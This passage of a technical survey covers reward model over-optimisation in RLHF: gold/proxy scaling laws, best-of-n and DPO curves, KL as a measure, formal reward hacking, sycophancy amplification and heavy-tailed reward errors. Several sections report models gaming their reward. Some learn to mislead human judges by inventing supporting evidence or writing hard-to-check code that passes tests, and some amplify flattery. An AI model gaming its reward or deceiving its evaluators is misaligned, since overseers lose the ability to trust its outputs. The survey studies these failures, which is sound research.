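Next, a trusted judge should label pairs of these answers to show whether the spread in scores reflects quality. With 500 independent pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence of a real difference between candidate reward models. Scoring lightly reworded copies of the same answers is also useful and takes little compute. If rewording changes the score as much as switching to a different answer does, the variance is mostly noise, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would be a mistake.

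The team should then read the answers to prompts whose scores are poor or vary little. If the answers are all good, the policy has little left to learn from the prompt, and the team can drop it. If good and bad answers get similar scores, the problem is the reward model. If none of the answers is good, a different reward model won't help much, and a short round of supervised fine-tuning is better. The team can also change the prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts them to the current policy for tasks where an AI judge scores answers against a rubric.

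Since none of these measures reliably predicts the outcome, the two or three best candidates should each get a short pilot run, evaluated by a judge not used in training. The resulting policies should be compared at equal KL divergence as well as after equal numbers of steps, because a comparison by steps alone will favour the reward model with the most widely spread scores.

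## How far to optimise before quality stops rising

A policy can over-optimise even a well-chosen reward model. Past some point, the score keeps rising while true quality falls. To find that point, researchers need a measure of true quality that was not used in training. Human judgements would work, but plotting quality throughout optimisation takes a great many of them, so most experiments use a second reward model instead.

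### Gold models and proxies

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A large "gold" reward model stands in for the human judges and defines true quality. It labels pairs of answers, and a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels. The policy then trains on the proxy's scores alone. At many points during training, the researchers score the policy's answers with both models and plot both scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

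The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and the team kept a tenth of the pairs for validation. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion. The team trained the policy with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

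### The curve for reinforcement learning

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under PPO closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The first term describes the gain, and the second bends the curve downward.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the slope $a - b - b\log d$ is zero when $\log d = a/b - 1 = 1$. True quality therefore peaks at $d = e$, a KL of $e^2$ (about 7.4 nats), where it is 1.36 standard deviations above its starting value. It falls back to that value when $\log d = a/b = 2$, at a KL of $e^4$ (about 55 nats).

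The curve has the same shape relative to its peak whatever the constants. When $d$ is $c$ times its value at the peak, the quality gain is $c(1 - \log c)$ times the peak gain. Quality therefore returns to its starting value at $e^2$ times the KL of the peak.

| KL, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 85% |
| Half | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
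| 7.4 times | 0% |

A run that stops at half the KL at which quality peaks loses only about 5% of the gain. Since nobody knows in advance exactly where the peak is, it makes sense to stop somewhat early. Without a KL penalty, KL in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so they reached half the KL of the peak after about 70% of the steps needed to get there.

The formula's slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't describe the first few updates. Gao and colleagues tried an alternative with a finite slope there, but it extrapolated much worse.

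Larger proxies could share the same $a$, while $b$ fell smoothly as they grew. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the best quality from 1.36 to 1.79. A KL limit copied from another team's run is therefore of very little use, even if that team used the same algorithm.

More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

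In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't change the curve of quality against KL divergence. It only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the curve, much as stopping training early would. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings, so it may not carry over to other runs.

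### Best-of-n selection

A simpler way to optimise against a reward model leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. Here Gao and colleagues found a different curve,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad \text{with KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing among 4 answers gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the original model, choosing among 1,000 gives 5.9, and choosing among 60,000 gives 10. The team settled on the formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then collected data up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new data well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to existing data.

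*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the KL formula is an upper bound. The true value is lower when answers repeat. In the three-answer example, where C scores highest, best-of-2 changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.55, 0.09 and 0.36. The actual KL is 0.16 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. As $n$ grows, the program returns C almost every time, so the actual KL approaches but never exceeds $\log(1/0.2)$, or 1.6 nats, while the formula keeps rising. For long answers, which rarely repeat, the difference is usually small.

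PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it starts to over-optimise at a higher KL. Best-of-n could not reach the 55 nats of the earlier example, because that would take about $10^{24}$ answers per prompt. At low KL, however, best-of-n is hard to beat. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified setting, that best-of-n comes close to the highest-scoring policy that any given KL allows. If that holds for real models, much of PPO's extra KL comes from changes to the text that don't raise the score.

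Gao and colleagues also plotted the gold score against the proxy score, leaving KL out. The two methods then looked much more alike. PPO needed a larger rise in the proxy score to get the same early improvement, but its gold score reached a higher peak.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible answer has a true quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, so $p$ stands for how much the comparisons on one prompt reveal about another. The policy learns from $M$ comparisons and may move at most $K$ nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about quality. They prove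 that its average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof has two parts. One bounds how much the policy can gain from its KL budget. For any $t > 0$, a standard inequality between averages and KL divergence shows that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The other part limits what the policy can gain from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and gives no information about any others, so choosing an answer outside the set gains nothing on average. About $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even if their exact qualities were known, the policy could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers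 cases where few or no answers are relevant.

With $p = 0.001$ and $M = 300{,}000$, about 600 compared answers are relevant to each prompt. The natural logarithm of 600 is about 6.4, so the data limit the gain to about $3.6\sigma$. At a KL of 2 nats, the KL budget is the tighter limit, at $2\sigma$. Beyond 6.4 nats, extra KL does not raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the data limit by only about 5%, and doubling the data limit would take about 65 trillion comparisons.

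Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow as $\log(pM)$. Nobody can measure $p$ directly, and values between 0.0001 and 0.01 would put the budget between 4 and 9 nats in this example, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a budget already found by experiment. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats if the optimiser used KL as efficiently as the theory assumes, but PPO does not.

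They also prove that a policy can achieve a gain of the same general form, but with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$, and only for a specially chosen set of comparisons. This guarantee requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4. When $p = 0.001$, that requires at least 8 million comparisons, so the guarantee does not apply to the example with 300,000. The theorems also do not show that quality must fall after the budget runs out. The reward model in the proof scores each answer at its expected quality given the data, and optimising such a model harder never lowers true quality on average. Quality falls in practice because real reward models make errors that this ideal one does not.

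The gold model was a public 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, always with 300 per prompt, so larger sets had more prompts. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, the team found the highest average gold score each proxy could produce, then fitted that peak as a function of $M$. A fit with an $R^2$ of 1 would explain all the variation in the peaks.

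| Proxy and labels, best-of-n | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With exact labels, the predicted form had an $R^2$ between 97% and 99% for all three proxy sizes. With noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking, $R^2$ was about 95% to 96%. The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. They are weaker evidence for the predicted square root of the logarithm, because that curve is almost a straight line in $\log M$ over this range. A straight line fit the 0.6B proxy about as well as the predicted form did, but with exact labels the predicted form fit the larger proxies better.

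The experiments used best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights a fixed pool of answers by the exponential of their proxy scores, as in the formula for the ideal policy. Neither method changes the language model's parameters. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences for future work, so the right optimisation budget for a PPO or GRPO run still has to be measured.

### The same pattern in DPO

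DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the quality of its outputs also rises and then falls as KL increases. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same log-ratios. For each method, they tried seven values of $\beta$ and plotted the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, against KL.

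Win rates rose and then fell for all three losses. Most runs of the largest model with weak regularisation peaked within the first quarter of an epoch, so a team that evaluates DPO only at the end of an epoch can easily miss its best checkpoint. The 1B model drifted furthest and began to get worse almost at once. Policy size had only a small effect in Gao and colleagues' runs, but a small DPO policy is also a small reward model, and small reward models did worse in both studies.

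IPO over-optimised less, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline in quality. IPO also reached lower KLs at the same $\beta$, which may explain most of the difference. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compared several offline losses and found that they reached similar peak quality at similar KLs. This suggests that changing the loss mainly changes how far the policy moves from the reference model at a given $\beta$.

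Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the DPO win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular equation, and extrapolating from a few early checkpoints would be risky.

Stopping too early or regularising too strongly also limits quality. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), story-writing policies trained with online DPO on the verdicts of smaller judge models. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated their stories in Elo, a scale computed from head-to-head comparisons. Weakening the regularisation by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Over that range, the policies gained more from moving further from the reference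 model than they lost by exploiting the judge.

Other runs in the same study continued after quality had peaked. When a 4B judge that reasoned before its verdict trained a 4B policy, the gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. In a separate comparison with this kind of judge, an 8B policy peaked around step 130 and a 4B policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end. Larger policies may cover the same distance in fewer steps, so a schedule that worked for a small policy can be too long for a larger one.

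### Whether KL measures optimisation pressure

KL works well as a measure of optimisation across runs of one method from one starting policy. Gao and colleagues say it should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Changes to a policy's punctuation or phrasing can add KL without affecting either score, and a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

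In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compare the two kinds of training at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They trained 770-million-parameter policies on four datasets, with an 11-billion-parameter gold model, and used the same IPO loss for offline training on fixed pairs and online training on fresh answers from the policy. With both methods, answer quality rose and then fell as KL increased. Online training generally gave better answers at the same KL and reached a higher peak on every dataset. This is a fair comparison of quality at a given KL, but it doesn't show that both methods had optimised the reward signal equally hard at that point, and a KL limit that suits one may stop the other too early.

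Policies with the same KL can also produce noticeably different answers. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports large differences in answer length that the measured KL did not reflect. KL estimates are also noisy because they are based on a limited sample of answers.

Even at a low KL, the score can rise without any gain in quality. Suppose the reference model would write some useless answer once in a million tries, and the reward model scores it 1,000 points above average. A policy that writes it 1% of the time raises its average score by 10 points at a KL of only 0.08 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough, some policies can reach any score at a KL arbitrarily close to zero while true quality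 stays the same. They looked for such errors in two public reward models and found scores that appeared light-tailed. For one of the models, a policy that wrote the best input their search found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points at a KL of 13 nats. This failure therefore seems unlikely for those two models.

Quality can fall early for more ordinary reasons. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model for legal questions that learned to avoid committing to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy fell from 50% to 33%, at a logged KL below 0.01. The test had only 84 questions, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but there was no sign of an initial improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible shapes for the quality curve, including a steady gain and a decline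 followed by a recovery. A team that expects quality to rise and then fall could therefore wait for a peak that has already passed or never existed.

Some training libraries log KL per token, and others log it for the whole answer. A reading of 0.007 nats per token is 3.5 nats over a 500-token answer. The curves in this section use whole-answer KL, so anyone comparing a training dashboard with them needs to know which figure the dashboard shows.

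### What a gold model misses

A gold model is also a reward model, and it makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues give an example from best-of-n, using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, its top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so this last step appears on the plot as an improvement.

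The gold and proxy models may also make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same model family. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models for the gold judge, the proxies and the policies. The gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody had checked it on stories the policies wrote. In one of the highest-rated runs with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. The gold judge also favoured policies trained by judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. A different model compared the outputs in two such settings and preferred those policies' stories in only 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give.

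Even a gold model that predicted human choices perfectly would measure approval, which can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their experiment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on tasks with known answers. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 to judge each program.

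| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | Up 18.3 points |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs. The question-answering models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people tended to write. The judges worked under tight time limits, and more time would probably have reduced their errors. But many preference datasets come from people who are also in a hurry, and a gold model trained on their choices would have rated all three runs as successes. If a program or an expert can check the answers to some of the training prompts,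 a team should plot correctness on those prompts next to the gold score, and stop when correctness levels off even if the gold score is still rising.

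## What makes a policy exploit the reward model's errors

A policy exploits a reward model's error when training makes some kind of answer more common because the reward model overrates it. All learned reward models make errors, but answer quality keeps rising for thousands of steps in some runs and falls almost at once in others. The extent of exploitation depends on which answers the errors favour, how large the largest errors are, how far the policy moves from the answers in the comparisons used to train the reward model, and whether developers retrain the reward model during fine-tuning.

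### Almost any imperfect reward can be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward under two reward functions. The two are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and no change that raises the score can lower true quality.

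A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still fail to meet this condition. Suppose answers A, B and C have true qualities of 1, 0 and 3, and a reward model scores them 1, 0 and 2. A policy that writes B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has an average quality of 1.2 and an average score of 0.8. A policy that always writes A averages 1 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the average score but lowers the average quality.

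Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable, meaning that no policy beats another on one reward while losing to it on the other, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The simplest version of the argument starts with a policy that is best under both rewards and a policy that is worst under both, which must exist if two non-constant rewards are unhackable. A mixture uses the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. For any other policy, one value of $\lambda$ gives a mixture that matches it on the first reward, and one value gives a mixture that matches it on the second. If these values differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other. The values must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies alike.

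For a language model, this means the score must equal true quality times a positive constant, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. No real reward model meets this condition. It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

Useful unhackable proxies do exist for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour. For example, the scores 1, 0 and 2 would be safe if the policy had to give the same answer every time. Skalse and colleagues also describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because cleaning only the attic would then earn more reward than cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more.

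The definition is deliberately strict, counting even tiny losses of quality and policies that training would never reach. A real network also can't produce every possible distribution over answers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Their result rules out a general guarantee that a learned reward is safe to maximise, but it doesn't show how likely harm is in a particular run.

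### Why quality can rise before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain how the same reward can help early in training and do harm later. It treats each policy as a point and each reward function as a direction. With one prompt and three possible answers, the policies form a triangle with a corner for each answer. Moving the policy in a reward function's direction raises the average of that reward as fast as possible.

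Suppose the true qualities of answers A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, but the reward model scores them 2, 3 and 0. It correctly gives C the lowest score but swaps the scores of the two good answers. After subtracting each reward's mean, the true and learned reward vectors are about 38 degrees apart. If the policy starts by writing each answer a third of the time, the steepest path for increasing the learned reward takes probability mainly from C.

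| Point on the path | A | B | C | Average score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C runs out | 40% | 60% | 0% | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The path improves both rewards as long as the angle is below 90 degrees and the policy is inside the triangle. At the edge, the policy can no longer take probability from C, so it can raise the score only by moving probability from A to B, which lowers quality. A softmax policy never quite reaches the edge but behaves similarly. Under the formula for the ideal policy, quality peaks at about 2.19 as $\beta$ falls, then declines toward 2.

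Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grid worlds, with proxies made by blending two random reward functions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure is not an estimate for language models, because their reward models' errors come from training and their own training doesn't start from a random policy.

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the angle is at most $\theta$, training should stop when the score gained per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the reward vector. In the example, the gain along the edge is 0.33 times that length, while $\sin 38°$ is about 0.62, so the rule stops training at the edge, where quality peaks. In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall, but using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also depends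 on a bound on the angle, and nobody knows the angle for a language model.

### Faults that are common among high-scoring answers

The triangle had only three answers. When there are many, it is more useful to ask which kinds become more common. Flattery is a familiar example, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition under which a KL-regularised policy becomes more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

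Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the fault and 0 otherwise. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Subtracting the original rate of the fault from the new one gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

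The fault becomes more common exactly when answers with it have a larger average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ than answers without it. Here $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, though the paper uses $\beta$ for its inverse. When $\beta$ is large, the weight is nearly linear in the score, so the fault becomes more common if answers with it have a higher mean score. When $\beta$ is small, the highest scores mostly determine the average weight.

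Suppose 20% of the reference model's replies flatter the user. The reward model scores half of these +2 because the flattery is graceful, and the other half −2 because it is clumsy. It scores all other replies 0.2. Flattering replies therefore have a mean score of 0, lower than the 0.2 for other replies.

| $\beta$ | Average weight, flattering replies | Average weight, other replies | Flattery after training |
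|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.005 | 1.010 | 19.9% |
| 4 | 1.128 | 1.051 | 21.1% |
| 1 | 3.762 | 1.221 | 43.5% |

The direction reverses at a $\beta$ of about 10. A team could conclude from the mean scores that its reward model discourages flattery, confirm this in a pilot with light optimization, and then see flattery more than double in the full run. Best-of-$n$ has the same effect. Choosing the best of 2 replies leaves flattery at 20%, while choosing the best of 4 raises it to 34% and the best of 8 to 57%.

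The size of the shift also depends on the starting policy. If a fraction $p$ of its answers have the fault, the numerator of the formula is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two average weights. A policy that almost never agrees with a false claim therefore shifts little towards doing so at first, though strong enough optimisation can still make a rare answer much more likely if its score is very high.

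Shapira and colleagues trace the score difference back to the judges. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing one, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward model fits it perfectly, agreeing answers have the higher mean score exactly when this average is positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower mean score. Suppose they win 60% of the time against nine-tenths of the corrections but only 1% of the time against the other tenth, which are excellent. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so their mean score is slightly lower.

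The team also conjectures that agreement bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because a labeler who holds the mistaken belief in the prompt will prefer answers that confirm it. They did not test this.

Researchers measured how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with the reward models. The answers that endorsed the error had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This rate was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

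As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ selection made sycophantic answers more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others. Some consistency was inevitable because the same reward model measured the score difference and picked the answers. The test is still informative because the score difference came from answers another model was instructed to write, yet it predicted what happened to answers written without such instructions.

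A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it started from, even though correction scored higher on most prompts. A minority of prompts can raise the overall rate if their score differences are larger or the policy is less certain on them, but a single before-and-after comparison can't confirm that this was the cause.

### How extreme the errors are

No reply in the flattery example scored above 2. Rare answers with enormous scores can be a worse problem, because a KL penalty may do little to keep the policy from exploiting them. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, and light-tailed if that chance shrinks exponentially or faster.

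Kwa and colleagues prove their result about heavy tails by moving a little probability onto answers with extremely high scores. Suppose the policy raises its probability of writing an answer that scores above $t$, so that this probability is now $10/t$. Since each such answer scores at least $t$, the average score rises by about 10 or more. The KL divergence depends on how rare those answers were before.

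| Threshold $t$ | KL cost if the original chance was $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.011 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

When scores have a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain in score with an arbitrarily small KL penalty by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. True quality hardly changes, because the policy answers as before almost all of the time. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite however large the KL coefficient $\beta$ is, so no optimal policy exists. A model with a limited answer length has a largest possible score, so its scores can't strictly have a heavy tail, but they may still follow a heavy-tailed curve far enough for the policy to exploit it.

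Light tails are much safer if the errors are also independent of quality. The score is $V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error, so the ideal policy weights each answer by $e^{V/\beta} \times e^{X/\beta}$. Independence means that the second factor doesn't affect the average of $V$. At a given $\beta$, the policy therefore gains as much quality as it would from a perfect reward model, and the error only increases the KL divergence needed to get that gain. For example, if quality and error are both normally distributed and the error has twice the standard deviation, then at a KL divergence of 8 nats a perfect reward model raises quality by 4 standard deviations and the imperfect one raises it by about 1.8, but more optimisation never lowers quality.

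Quality fell in the gold-model experiments, so independent, light-tailed errors can't fully explain the results. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. Errors that favour a particular kind of answer, such as flattery, can lower quality without any extreme scores.

The theorem by Kwa and colleagues also shows only that bad policies with low KL exist, not that training finds them. A policy gradient can't reinforce an answer that appears once in $10^{12}$ tries, because a normal run will never sample it. They think KL and the score are more likely to both keep growing, which could still allow quality to improve.

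Their finding of light tails in two public reward models rests partly on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat and scored by Starling 7B, and on 30,000 strings of random tokens scored by both Starling and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's results on the random tokens were ambiguous. The team infers from the scores that the errors are probably light-tailed too. A sample of 16,000 contains little information about answers that appear once in a million tries, so they added the search for high-scoring inputs.

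Newer evidence suggests the same but is limited. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) shows scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent reward model, for 5,000 continuations of each of two partial answers to a competition maths problem. The upper tails of the scores closely matched a truncated normal distribution. The sample is narrow because it contains only maths continuations from a 1-billion-parameter model, and the fit describes the scores rather than the errors in them.

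Tails are also easy to mismeasure, as Zhou (2026) found with a toxicity classifier in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. The tail index is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavier one. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the two values were 0.907 and 0.916. Even these high values came from fitting the wrong kind of curve to scores confined between 0 and 1. After a logit transformation, which removes those limits, all four models tested had an index near or below zero. A team measuring its reward model should therefore use raw scores before any sigmoid, collect tens of thousands of answers, and check that the estimate stays the same when the tail cut-off changes.

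Some papers use "heavy tail" differently. In *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), scores have a fixed maximum, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to it. Hsu, Lei and Chen argue that prompts with such tails call for a more cautious rule than best-of-$n$, which is more likely on those prompts to select answers whose extreme scores are badly wrong about their quality. Because these scores are bounded, they can't produce the failure in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

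If a reward model did have heavy tails, a different penalty could restrain the policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios than the KL divergence does, also limits the rise in the score for a broad class of heavy tails. In the heavy-tailed column above, the order-2 Rényi divergence stays at about 4.6 nats for the two larger thresholds, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. One set of their experiments created the heavy tail by applying a power transformation to ordinary scores, so it tests the penalty under heavy tails but isn't evidence that real reward models have them.

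### Leaving the answers the reward model was fitted on

A reward model's errors change during training because the policy keeps changing the answers the reward model has to score. Suppose an answer with level of detail $x$ has quality $2x - x^2$, which peaks at $x = 1$ and falls back to zero at $x = 2$. The reward model can fit only a straight line, and the answers in the comparisons lie around $x = 0$, where quality rises at a rate of about 2 per unit of detail. The best line therefore slopes upward. It would still slope upward with more comparisons of the same kind, and the policy would keep adding detail past $x = 1$ and then past $x = 2$.

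Fitting a reward model finds the weights that best match the judges on answers from the SFT model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, different weights will generally fit best on the current policy's answers. Even unlimited comparisons from the SFT model don't remove this gap, so the policy gradient can remain wrong.

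New comparisons on the policy's current answers would fix this, but they cost money and time. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old ones. They multiply each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

so that pairs the current policy would be likely to write count for more. Suppose the SFT model gave A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the current policy gives them 24%, 5% and 71%. The pair A and C then has a weight of about 1.7, B and C about 0.6, and A and B about 0.08. The refitted reward model concentrates on telling A from C, which is the distinction the policy now needs.

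OCRM trains the policy for a while, refits the reward model with these weights, and then continues training. It also restarts the KL penalty from the current policy, because the new reward model should be accurate there. The table shows how often a gold reward model scored the policy's answer higher than the dataset's reference answer.

| Policy and task | Ordinary PPO or GRPO | OCRM, two refits |
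|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat answers | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, short chat answers | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The reweighting probably explains only a small part of this.

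For a long answer, the ratio of probabilities can be extremely large or small. If both answers in a pair have become $e^{10}$ times as likely, the weight is about 485 million, and that pair could dominate the loss. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so it would be useless here. In their main language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001. This reduces a weight of 485 million to about 1.02, so they in effect refitted the reward model on almost the original data.

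In their own ablation, about two-thirds of the total gain came instead from moving the KL reference. On summaries with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Each figure comes from a single run, and in the main experiments results varied by 2 or 3 points between seeds. Lowering $\beta$ in ordinary PPO helped but didn't match the full method.

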